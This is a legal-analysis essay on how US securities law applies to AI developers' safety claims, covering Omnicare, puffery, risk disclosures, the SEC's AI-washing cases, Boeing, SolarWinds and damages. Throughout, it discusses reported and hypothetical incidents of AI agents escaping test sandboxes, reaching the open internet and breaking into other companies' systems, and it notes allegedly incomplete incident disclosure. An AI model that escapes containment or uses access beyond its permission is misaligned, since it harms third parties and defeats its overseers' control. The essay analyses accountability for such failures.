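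Suppose a publicly traded AI developer's agents escape from twelve tests in one quarter, and it expects to delay its next model as a result. If it mentions neither the testing nor the delay in its quarterly report, it has probably breached Item 303, but investors cannot sue over the silence under Rule 10b-5(b). If it reports that it "found and fixed two escapes", it has told a half-truth by omitting the other ten. California's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents raises a similar question. Publishing 27 would not be misleading if OpenAI presented them as examples, but it might be if readers had good reason to think the list was complete.

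The ruling leaves other ways to challenge an omission. Section 11 covers a company's failure to state required facts in its registration statement, so investors in a public offering could sue over an undisclosed trend. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the SEC can still enforce Item 303, and it did not decide whether the parts of Rule 10b-5 on fraudulent schemes can apply to silence. But a developer that publishes nothing about its safety tests usually faces less risk of a shareholder lawsuit than one that publishes a partial account.

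### "We believe our safeguards are adequate"

Companies often phrase safety claims as beliefs. The leading case on statements of belief involved Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes. The company said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11. The funds did not dispute that Omnicare had sincerely believed its contracts were lawful.

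In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Kagan distinguished a statement of fact ("the coffee is hot") from an opinion ("I think the coffee is hot"). A sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But if executives write "we believe our safeguards are adequate" and privately think otherwise, they have misstated a fact about what they believe. If they add "because a separate team reviews every test log" and no such team exists, that supporting claim is false even if they sincerely believe the safeguards are adequate.

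A sincere opinion can also mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer, or has ignored its lawyers' advice. An AI company that says it believes its safeguards work would be in much the same position if nobody had tested them, or if its safety team had tested them and reported that they did not work.

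A company does not have to disclose every doubt. The Court said that if one junior lawyer had objected and six senior colleagues had approved, leaving out the objection would not make the opinion misleading. Researchers at AI companies often disagree about safety, so this rule will protect many optimistic statements, but fewer when the person objecting runs the relevant team. Anthropic did not tell investors that it believed it was on course to align superintelligence. If it had, they could have pointed out that its own head of alignment science disagreed, though his view was already public.

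The more specific an opinion is, the more checking readers will assume the company did. "We believe we detect 99% of escapes" is therefore riskier than "we believe our monitoring is adequate". Courts also consider an industry's customs, which could make AI cases harder to win. Companies are commonly expected to ask a lawyer before calling their conduct lawful, but AI developers have no agreed standard for how much testing justifies the word "adequate". Investors must also identify particular facts about what the company checked or knew. The U.S. Supreme Court admitted that this is "no small task", and few outsiders have such facts when they file a lawsuit.

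Omnicare warned that companies would stop offering opinions if they could be liable for them in this way. The Court disagreed, because sellers have strong commercial reasons to praise what they sell. A company can also protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or admitting how tentative it is. Such disclosure would improve safety claims, since "adequate, based on two weeks of testing by six people" is much more useful than "adequate". *Omnicare* interpreted Section 11, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has applied the same tests to Rule 10b-5 since 2017.

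### Puffery and round-the-clock monitoring

The closest precedent for the monitoring claim is a case against JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar-panel manufacturer. The company told investors in its prospectus that it had installed pollution-control equipment and that its environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day. Investors alleged that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution at the time. In 2014 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, let their case continue.

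JinkoSolar's environmental teams may well have been on duty, as the company had said, but its description could still mislead investors by giving them the impression that the controls worked. Similarly, an AI company could not defend a claim of "constant monitoring" simply by proving that its software was always running if its staff had been letting tests continue after serious alerts.

The same court, the Second Circuit, reached the opposite result in *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had bought a Medicare insurer for $3.8 billion. It told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. Its code of ethics stressed integrity. Over about 20 months, the Medicare regulator sent Cigna more than 75 violation notices, and in January 2016 it stopped the company from enrolling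 new Medicare customers.

The Second Circuit nevertheless dismissed the suit, describing it as an attempt to turn mismanagement into securities fraud. It called the statements in the ethics code a textbook example of puffery. The court also found Cigna's statements about its policies and spending too generic for investors to rely on as assurances that the company was obeying the rules. Cigna had surrounded those statements with remarks about how complex the rules were, which suggested caution.

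Courts would probably treat "We have established policies and procedures for testing frontier models" the same way. It would be hard to call that statement false even if half the tests had gone wrong. This seriously limits securities law as a check on AI companies, because they can word many of their safety claims this way and still sound almost as reassuring.

Courts don't dismiss every general assurance, though. *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*, by Pomerantz, a law firm that represents investors, describes a later case against Signet Jewelers. Signet argued that the Cigna ruling required the judge to dismiss claims about the protections against harassment in its codes of conduct and ethics. Judge Colleen McMahon refused, saying the ruling had not changed the law on materiality. A court might likewise be less willing to dismiss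 a claim over a vague safety promise if a company made the promise in reply to reports that its agents had escaped. The SEC has also brought cases against the software company SolarWinds and the aircraft maker Boeing over assurances about specific products.

### Warning that something "could" happen when it already has

In spring 2018, Google's investigators found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had for three years let outside developers collect personal data that users had marked as private. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs, so it could not tell who had misused the data. According to investors who later sued, Google's legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would "almost guarantee" that chief executive Sundar Pichai would have to testify before Congress, and the executives decided to say nothing. In its next two quarterly reports,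 Google's parent, Alphabet, referred investors to its earlier warnings that security problems could harm its business and said its risk factors had not materially changed.

In *State of Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a warning about what "could" or "may" happen can mislead investors if the company knows that it has already happened. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the security flaw at issue, that no financial or medical data had leaked, and that its revenue had kept rising. The court rejected all three arguments, reasoning that a flaw lasting three years was evidence of wider problems with Google's security and that Google's business depended on users' trust. An AI company would probably make the same arguments about an escaped agent, and they would be especially weak if the company promoted itself as the careful developer.

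The Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims about Alphabet's more enthusiastic assurances, including chief executive Pichai's remark that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program". The company still faced a fraud claim over a dry sentence in a quarterly report. The court also dismissed a claim based on Google's failure to send anyone to a Senate hearing, because not attending is not a statement.

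Two years later, the Ninth Circuit went further in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). A researcher had used a personality quiz to collect data on more than 30 million Facebook users, most of whom had not consented, and had shared it with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The investors alleged that Facebook knew of the misuse well before February 2017. In its annual report that month, Facebook told investors only that improper access to user data "could" harm its business.

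Facebook argued that it had warned about harm to its business, and that the investors had not shown any such harm by then. The majority answered that the improper access had already happened, so the company could not present it as hypothetical, even if it did not yet know how much damage would follow. Judge Bumatay dissented on this point because Facebook had never said it was free of significant breaches. He was right about the literal wording, but an ordinary reader would probably expect a company warning about leaks to mention one affecting 30 million people.

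Facebook had also admitted that hackers and viruses had affected its systems in the past, but this did not help it because Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data in a different way. One general admission by an AI company may therefore not cover every kind of incident. Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "have been" circumvented might not have covered the incidents in which four models reached other organisations' systems, but Anthropic described those separately.

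Facebook appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which agreed to decide whether a risk disclosure is misleading if it omits a past event that poses no known risk of future harm to the business. The Justice Department sided with the investors, arguing in its brief that its preferred test did not require such harm to be certain. *U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses Facebook Case, Saying Writ Improvidently Granted* (2024), from The D&O Diary, a blog about lawsuits against company directors and officers, cites press reports that at least some justices seemed sceptical of Facebook's arguments. Sixteen days after the hearing, the Court dismissed the case in one sentence, in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), without answering the question.

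The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore still applies in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Other courts may disagree. When Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to hear its own earlier case, it claimed that six appeals courts were divided over whether risk factors must mention past events. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, held in an unpublished ruling that a warning about the future generally does not mislead investors about the present.

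Critics say the rule encourages companies to disclose too much. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) argues that companies will list immaterial past incidents and confuse investors. The foundation had filed a brief supporting Facebook. The worry is reasonable for AI because agents under test may break minor rules every day. But investors can sue only over material omissions, so a company does not have to list every minor violation.

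*De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures*, which the law firm Morrison Foerster published a week after the Alphabet ruling, suggests an easier alternative to disclosure, which is to add a disclaimer that the listed risks may already have happened. This may help the company in court, but it gives investors no new information and would be a weak defence if the company was hiding something serious.

### An agent that "could" escape

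A listed company's annual report might include this risk factor: "Our agents could escape from testing environments, which could harm our reputation." If the company already knows of three escapes, the statement is probably misleading under the Ninth Circuit's rule, provided the escapes were material. An agent that reached a public software library for an hour might not matter to investors, but one that broke into another company's servers very likely would.

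Under Rule 10b-5, investors would then have to show who knew. In the Alphabet case, the judges inferred that Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, had known about the flaw, partly because Pichai reported to him and the two had approved a plan to close Google+ to consumers. If only the engineers on call had known about the three escapes, the investors would probably lose. If the same sentence had appeared in an S-1, investors suing under Section 11 would not have to show who knew.

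The company might also argue that investors already knew. Leaving a fact out of a report does not mislead investors who have learned it from other sources. Facebook tried this defence because newspapers had reported part of the Cambridge Analytica story. The Ninth Circuit rejected it because Facebook had said it was still investigating and had not confirmed any wrongdoing. If OpenAI's future S-1 warned that agents "could" escape, the company could argue that investors knew about the Hugging Face attack, but it could not say the same of incidents it had never made public.

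A better sentence would be "Our agents have escaped from testing environments three times, once entering another company's systems, and may do so again." The Ninth Circuit earlier rejected a similar claim against Tesla, partly because Tesla had acknowledged already having the kind of difficulties it warned about.

Statements about what an investigation found raise a related problem. In March 2017 a Facebook spokesperson said that the company's investigation "to date" had found nothing that suggested wrongdoing. The courts rejected a claim over this statement because the investors had not adequately alleged that Facebook knew Cambridge Analytica was still using the data after promising to delete it. According to the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), that claim is now permanently out of the case. Claims about much plainer assurances, such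 as "every person gets to control who gets to see their content", were still in dispute eight years after the first lawsuit. Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of its models pursuing goals of their own resembles Facebook's statement about its investigation. Investors might have a case if they could show that Anthropic had hardly looked for such evidence.

### Forecasts and the safe harbour

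In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts, or "forward-looking statements", made by companies that already file reports with the SEC. Investors cannot win a private suit over such a statement if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Without such warnings, investors must still prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false.

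In a Ninth Circuit case, the safe harbour protected Twitter's statements about its plans for an advertising product, even though Twitter did not disclose the effect of a software bug that it knew was affecting the product. Twitter had told investors that it would improve the product gradually and that it was "not there yet". Facebook's risk factors did not get the same protection, because its general warnings that it could not provide "absolute security" did not acknowledge the misuse it allegedly knew about.

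An AI company could therefore say in an annual report that it expects its safeguards to keep pace with its models, provided it explains specifically why they might not. The safe harbour would not cover the statement "Our safeguards are keeping pace", because that is a claim about the present.

The usual reason for excluding initial public offerings is that a company going public has no record of public reporting, so investors have little basis for judging its forecasts. The forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus therefore fall outside the safe harbour, though those in its later reports can qualify. OpenAI cannot use the safe harbour while it remains private or for its own initial public offering.

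Companies going public can still use a defence that courts developed, known as "bespeaks caution". In a well-known 1993 case, buyers of bonds for the Trump Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City sued over a prospectus stating that the casino was expected to earn enough to pay its debts. They lost because the prospectus also explained in detail why it might not. Standard warnings are not enough for this defence, so a company would have to explain what could go wrong with its own safeguards.

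Warnings can also defeat legal claims about statements that are not forecasts, because judges read each sentence in context. An investor who claimed to have thought Anthropic's safeguards were reliable would have to explain why its admission that they "are incomplete" did not change their mind. The company's warning that it may become worse at measuring alignment would help its defence if a favourable test result later proved wrong. But a warning cannot make a false statement of present fact true. Adding "no monitoring system is perfect" to the monitoring claim would not help, because the company would still have said "all" and "constant".

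The table applies these tests to six statements in a listed company's annual report, starting with the riskiest. It assumes the facts are material and does not address whether investors could prove scienter and a resulting loss.

| Statement | What the company knows | Likely outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All our internal tests run in sealed environments under constant monitoring" | Some tests had open internet access and nobody was watching | Misleading | It is a precise claim about the present, and it is false |
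| "Our agents could escape from testing environments" | Three have escaped | Misleading in California; less certain elsewhere | The company presents a past event as only a possibility |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | Its safety team has reported that they do not work | Probably misleading | Readers would expect the belief to fit what the company knows |
| "We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models" | The outcome is uncertain, and the report explains specifically why | Probably protected | The safe harbour covers it, though it would not in an initial public offering |
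| "We are deeply committed to safety" | Several tests have gone badly wrong | Probably not actionable | It is puffery |
| "Our agents have escaped from tests three times and may do so again" | Three have escaped, and the report describes the serious case | Not misleading | The company has disclosed the event as well as the risk |

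## Can the SEC's cases against "AI washing" reach safety claims?

The SEC can also sue over misleading statements, and it has less to prove than a private investor does. It doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, and under one part of the securities laws it doesn't have to prove scienter. Since March 2024 it has used these powers against AI washing, which means exaggerating what a company's AI does or falsely claiming that the company uses AI. These cases have all been about whether the technology works or whether the business is real.

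### From robo-advisers to drive-throughs

The first two defendants were small investment advisers. Delphia, a Toronto firm, said it fed clients' data into AI that could predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". According to the SEC (2024), Delphia had no such technology. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC relied on the Investment Advisers Act and a rule against untrue statements in advisers' advertisements, neither of which it could use against an AI developer.

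In June 2024 the SEC (2024) sued Ilit Raz, the founder of a recruitment startup called Joonko, for allegedly raising at least $21 million by inventing customers and revenue. When an investor became suspicious, Raz allegedly produced forged contracts and bank statements. The SEC's enforcement director at the time called the scheme "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords". Because the alleged lies were mainly about customers and revenue, the case would have been much the same if Joonko had sold almost any other product.

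The case against Presto Automation is more useful. Presto, then listed on Nasdaq, sold a system that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs, and it told investors in five registration statements that the system eliminated "human order taking". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own software could not complete a single order without a person, and contractors in places such as the Philippines and India typed the orders in. Before it used its own software, Presto had presented another company's technology as its own. Its executives knew about the human help, and in January 2023 one of them complained that the company was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work".

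Despite these messages, the SEC did not accuse Presto of intentional fraud. It used Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which forbids obtaining money or property through a material misstatement when offering or selling securities. The SEC can win under this section by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Most courts do not let private investors sue under it. The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for checking that its filings were accurate. It ordered Presto not to break the law again but, after considering the company's poor finances, imposed no penalty.

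In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases without human involvement, when contract workers were entering orders by hand. New York prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud on the same day, and he has pleaded not guilty. Nate had no public shareholders. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) notes that the case concerned private fundraising and was the first of its kind under the new Trump administration. The SEC could bring a similar case over claims OpenAI makes when raising money privately.

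The cases the SEC added in September 2026 were cruder. According to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026), hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI trading schemes. In *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, Romero (2026) describes one in which two shell entities allegedly impersonated real financial advisers, advertised AI trading signals that did not exist, and took $12.5 million from over 300 people.

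| Defendant | Alleged or established falsehood | Main legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | Investment Advisers Act | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser and offered expert AI forecasts | Investment Advisers Act | $175,000 penalty |
| Joonko's founder, June 2024 | It had more than 100 customers and over $1 million in revenue | General antifraud laws | The SEC sought penalties, repayment and a ban from running public companies; prosecutors brought criminal charges |
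| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its system took orders without people | Section 17(a)(2); rules on company reports and disclosure controls | Cease-and-desist order, no penalty |
| Nate's founder, April 2025 | Its app used AI to buy goods without people | Section 17(a); Rule 10b-5 | Both the civil and criminal cases were still in their early stages in June 2026 |
| Operators of a fake crypto platform, September 2026 | It had AI trading signals | Securities fraud | SEC lawsuit over $12.5 million |

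Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) finds the same pattern in much older technology cases, where a company claims its product can do something that it cannot do, or can do only with help the company has hidden. The law firm considers the Nate case important because it is the first case over AI claims to head for trial. Companies that settled with the SEC admitted nothing, so judges have had little chance to say where the limits are.

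All of these businesses were small, and most of their claims were easy to disprove once someone checked how the product worked. A frontier developer's models plainly work, so if the company misleads investors, it is more likely to do so about how well it controls its models.

### Does it matter to investors that a safeguard failed?

Neither Section 17(a) nor Rule 10b-5 distinguishes between claims about ability and claims about safety. Presto told investors that no people were involved when people were doing the work. A company that makes a false monitoring claim does nearly the opposite by telling investors that someone is watching when nobody is.

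A case against the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, is an even closer match. Kubient sold software that was supposed to detect when programs rather than people were viewing online advertisements. It reported in its public offering documents that the software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the software had analysed no actual data. The chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to Quinn Emanuel. An AI developer that invented a detection rate for its escape monitoring would be making much the same kind of false claim.

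In a case from the same survey, the SEC alleged that the former head of Stimwave, a medical-device startup, falsely told investors that the Food and Drug Administration had approved a device that included a nonfunctional piece of plastic. AI developers don't need such approval to release a model, but they often mention that outside experts have tested it. If a company made up such a test while raising money, the SEC would hardly need a new legal theory to bring a case.

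Materiality would be harder to prove for a safety claim than in these cases. When investors learned the truth about Nate or Presto, they learned that the company had less to sell than it had claimed. When an agent escapes its sandbox and breaks into another company, it shows that the underlying model is very good at hacking, so some investors might value the developer more highly. The SEC would still have to show that the failure hurt the business.

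Safety claims are also harder for outsiders to check. A customer can notice that a shopping app is slow or that a voice system makes strange mistakes, but usually only people inside a developer can see whether anyone was watching a test. The SEC would probably need a tip from one of them.

### Boeing's assurances about the 737 MAX

The SEC has already punished Boeing over safety assurances about the 737 MAX. In October 2018, one of the planes crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. An internal review soon concluded that the software was an "airplane safety issue", and Boeing began redesigning it. About a month after the crash, Boeing issued a press release that highlighted the parts of an Indonesian report pointing to pilot error and poor maintenance. The company also assured readers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane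 that has ever flown the skies", but did not mention its internal review.

In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. About six weeks later the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through the regulators' certification process. The SEC found that he already knew of information that cast doubt on this claim. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that both had been negligent, as it later did with Presto, so it did not have to show that they meant to deceive anyone.

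The Boeing case is the best precedent for treating a safety claim as securities fraud. Boeing's comparison with every airplane that has ever flown sounds like puffery, and a judge might have agreed. The SEC answered that the company had a specific internal finding that suggested otherwise. An AI company that calls its models "as safe as any on the market" would be in a similar position if its own safety team had just reported that an important safeguard did not work.

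A published safety framework mostly describes what a developer intends to do, so the Boeing case applies less to the framework than to what executives say about it after an accident. An executive who tells investors that "we followed our framework, and it worked as designed" is describing past conduct, and repeats Muilenburg's mistake if the company's reviewers have already found a gap in the framework.

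But the SEC acted only after 346 people had died and regulators around the world had grounded the plane, which cost Boeing many billions of dollars, so the plane's safety clearly mattered to investors. An escaped AI agent that did little damage would make a much weaker case. The penalty was also small, equal to about one day of Boeing's 2022 revenue, and Muilenburg had left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Shareholders separately sued the company's directors.

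### SolarWinds' security page

An AI company can learn more about the web page itself from the case against SolarWinds. In 2020 the company discovered that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in updates to its network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described strong password practices and careful limits on who could use which systems. Employees had been telling one another for years that the password practices and access limits were poor.

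In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, let the fraud claims over that page continue. SolarWinds argued that it had written the page for customers, but the judge replied that investors could read it too, and that it was part of the total mix of information available to them. He thought the SEC had alleged a large enough gap between the page and the company's actual practices, and enough facts to suggest that Brown knew about the gap.

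Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's other claims. He considered the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts too general to mislead investors, and he found that the company had warned clearly enough about cyberattacks in its risk factors. He also rejected the SEC's argument that the company broke a law on internal accounting controls by having weak password and access controls.

Securities law can therefore reach a safety framework on a developer's website even if it was written for customers, researchers or officials. Judges would examine it sentence by sentence. In *SolarWinds*, the court let the SEC pursue claims based on specific statements, comparable to "Only 40 employees can access our model weights" (the files that contain a trained model), but dismissed claims based on general assurances, comparable to "we hold ourselves to the highest standards of security."

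The ruling is of little help with a framework's promises about future conduct. A company can also protect itself by changing "we do" to "we aim to", and a lawyer who has read the decision might well recommend that change.

The part about accounting controls also means the SEC cannot use that law to punish a developer for poor safeguards. It has to find a statement that misdescribes them, or a failure in the company's disclosure controls.

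In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped what remained of the case and said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Engelmayer's ruling still stands, but other judges do not have to follow it. No court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud. The dismissal showed AI companies that the current SEC was willing to drop a case over an allegedly misleading security page after winning the argument that investors could rely on that page.

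### Would today's SEC bring the case?

In February 2025 the SEC replaced its crypto and cyber unit with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, which has about 30 staff. Its remit includes fraud involving AI and misleading cybersecurity disclosures by listed companies. In principle that covers a false statement about an agent escaping into another company's network, but the SEC presented the unit mainly as protecting retail investors from scams.

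The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, has since shown some interest in the large AI companies. In an interview on 30 October 2026, four days after Anthropic's registration statement became public, he confirmed that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Where companies do not give investors accurate material information, he said, "enforcement will be present". *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) explains that he spoke amid fears of a financial bubble fed by circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that Woodcock's lawyers are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. A safety claim could fit either description, but he doesn't seem to have had safety claims in mind.

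His division now brings far fewer cases. The SEC filed 583 enforcement actions in the year to September 2024, 456 the next year and 348 the year after that, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion to $343 million over the same period, so Boeing's $200 million would have been more than half of the latest total. Cases over fraudulent offerings and cases against investment advisers dominated the 2026 list. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the SEC has lost hundreds of enforcement staff in two years.

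The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, does not accept that fewer cases mean weaker enforcement. When it published its 2025 results, the SEC (2026) complained that its previous leaders had spent resources on headlines and inflated case counts. Its main example was 95 actions, with $2.3 billion in penalties, against firms that had failed to keep records of employees' messages. It said these cases had identified no direct harm to investors. It added that fraud cases often take two years or more, so its new priorities might not show results for some time. The SEC (2026) later reported returning $731 million to harmed investors in fiscal 2026, nearly three times as much as the year before, and said that two-thirds of its standalone cases named at least one individual.

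The SEC also has good reasons for restraint that are specific to AI safety. Its staff are experts on disclosure and have no special ability to judge whether a developer's tests are good enough. If they started extracting settlements over "inadequate" safeguards, they would create a safety standard that Congress never passed, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Current shareholders also ultimately pay for a penalty on the company, and some of them were the people it misled.

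Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, argues for aggressive enforcement against AI washing because competition pushes companies to exaggerate, and investors, regulators and consumers all depend on accurate descriptions of the technology. That argument applies at least as well to safety, since a developer under pressure to release quickly has a reason to exaggerate how carefully it tested its model. The case for restraint is strongest when the SEC would have to decide whether a safeguard was good enough. It is weak for the monitoring claim, because the company set its own standard by writing "all" and "constant".

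In November 2023 OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors. No public case followed. The SEC rarely explains why it closes an investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing wrong, could not prove its suspicions or lost interest.

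In 2026 six state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's investments, a subject separate from OpenAI's safety claims. The request did not require the agency to act. The SEC has long experience investigating whether investors knew about executives' possible conflicts of interest, including those created by outside holdings. It could therefore scrutinize OpenAI much more closely without asking how the company tests its models. The House of Representatives has its own inquiry into Altman.

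### What the SEC could do about the monitoring claim

Suppose a developer publishes the monitoring claim on its website in June and repeats it in a presentation to investors who buy $5 billion of its private shares in July. One of its teams had seen agents reach the open internet in May, but the employee who wrote the claim did not know this and believed what they wrote.

Under Rule 10b-5, the employee's honest belief could be a serious obstacle for the SEC. It would matter much less under Section 17(a)(2), where the question would be whether a reasonably careful company would have asked the people who run its tests before making such a sweeping claim. Checking with them would probably have taken one phone call. The SEC could not use the disclosure controls rule it used against First American, because that rule applies only to companies that file regular reports.

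The presentation would matter because, under Section 17(a)(2), the SEC must show that the company obtained money or property by means of the false statement. In Presto's case, the SEC could point to about $55.5 million from one private sale of shares and $9.5 million from another. If the developer had made the monitoring claim only on its website, its lawyers would argue that the investors had bought their shares for other reasons. The *SolarWinds* ruling would help the SEC answer that investors read company websites, but the SEC could link the claim to the purchases much more easily with a slide from the presentation.

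The SEC would still have to prove materiality, which would depend on what the escaped agents had done. Even if the agents had broken into another company, the SEC's current leadership might prefer to assign its reduced staff to cases where people have lost their savings to fraud.

A negligence case would also not allow the SEC to seek a ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company, which may be the sanction executives fear most. The SEC can ask a court for that ban only when a violation involves scienter. It is seeking one against Nate's founder, whom it accuses of knowing that his claims were false. Muilenburg, whom it accused only of negligence, paid $1 million and remained free to run another public company.

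## What would investors have to prove, and what could they recover?

Boeing settled with the SEC for $200 million, far less than its shareholders lost when the 737 MAX failed. Investors can sue for such losses, usually through a class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone harmed in the same way. They have to prove more than the SEC does. When the false statement was about safety, the hardest part is often working out how much of the loss the statement caused.

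### The elements of a Rule 10b-5 suit

In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), Judge Patrick Higginbotham lists six things an investor must prove under Rule 10b-5: a material misstatement or misleading omission, scienter, a connection with buying or selling a security, reliance, an economic loss, and loss causation, meaning that the misstatement or omission caused the loss.

Many suits fail on scienter before investors have seen any internal company documents. Since 1995, an investor's complaint has had to identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and give facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2007 that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors usually cannot demand internal records until the judge has refused to dismiss the case, so their lawyers rely on former employees, leaks and official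 investigations for evidence of what executives knew.

Suppose a listed developer had made the monitoring claim and later published a technical report as frank as OpenAI's. The report would probably be enough to show that the claim was false. But it might also help the company on scienter, because it would describe a team that had seen the warnings and leaders who had not understood them. A judge could find that more plausible than a deliberate lie. That would change if an email showed that the person who approved the claim had been told about the alerts, but investors would need someone to leak it.

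Few shareholders read a company's security page, but they can still prove that they relied on a false statement there. Since 1988, courts have presumed that the price in a well-developed market reflects all public information, including false information, so anyone who buys at that price relies on the falsehood indirectly. To use the presumption, investors must show that the statement was public and material, that the market was efficient, and that they traded after the statement and before the truth came out. Without it, each member of a class would have to prove what they had read, and few class actions could go ahead. OpenAI's private investors cannot use the presumption, because no such market exists for their shares. Each would have to show that they personally relied on the claim, perhaps by producing the slide that contained it.

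The company can defeat the presumption by proving that the statement did not affect the share price. The monitoring claim might not have moved the price on the day of publication, since investors may already have assumed that monitoring was in place. The plaintiffs would answer that the claim kept an inflated price from falling, and most courts accept this "price maintenance" argument in principle.

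The U.S. Supreme Court made the argument harder to use for vague statements in *Goldman Sachs Group v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021). Goldman had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first". In 2010 the SEC accused the bank of selling clients a mortgage investment without telling them that a hedge fund betting against the investment had helped choose its contents, and Goldman's shares fell. The Court held that judges deciding whether a statement affected the share price must consider how generic it was. If the statement was generic and the later bad news was specific, the fall is weaker evidence that the statement had been holding the price up. The company still has to persuade the judge that the statement had no effect. Goldman eventually did, and in 2023 the Second Circuit ordered the class broken up.

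A lawsuit over the statement "We take safety seriously" could therefore fail even if a judge did not dismiss the statement as puffery, because news of an agent breaking into another company does not directly contradict it. A lawsuit over "constant monitoring" could rely on news that nobody was watching the tests, which directly contradicts that phrase.

### Section 11 and the problem of tracing

Buyers who sue under Section 11 over a registration statement do not have to prove scienter, and usually do not have to prove reliance or loss causation either. The company's directors, the executives who signed the statement and the underwriters (the banks that sell the offering) can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care and had good grounds to believe the statement. The company cannot use that defence, but it can argue that a buyer already knew the truth, or prove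 that something other than the misstatement caused some or all of the loss.

However, buyers must trace their shares to that particular registration statement, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case about the software company Slack. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) describes how the Second Circuit applied the rule last March to investors in Barclays Bank securities. The investors lost because they had received their securities through a reverse split, which the registration statement did not cover.

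For some months after a typical public offering, employees and early backers cannot sell their shares, so anyone who buys on the exchange is almost certainly getting registered shares. Once the insiders start selling unregistered shares into the same market, a later buyer can rarely tell which kind they hold. Section 11 also has a final deadline of three years after the offering, while Rule 10b-5 allows five years after the violation. If a false claim about testing stays hidden for four years after the offering, buyers can no longer sue under Section 11.

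### The monitoring claim in dollars

A hypothetical listed AI developer has 1 billion shares, trading at a steady $100. In March it makes the monitoring claim in its annual report. Over the next six months investors buy 200 million shares, which they still hold in September. Then the company's agents escape from a test and break into a payments firm's systems, and reporters discover that nobody had been monitoring them. The next day the shares close at $78.

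The investors' expert would start with an event study, a statistical comparison of the share price with the market and similar companies. Suppose it shows that similar shares fell 2% that day for unrelated reasons. That would account for $2 of the fall and leave $20 a share, or $4 billion across 200 million shares.

But the break-in would have hurt the company even if it had said nothing about monitoring. It has to compensate the payments firm, delay its next model and deal with regulators. If those costs account for $14 of the fall, only $6 comes from investors learning that the company had misled them about its controls, and damages shrink to $1.2 billion.

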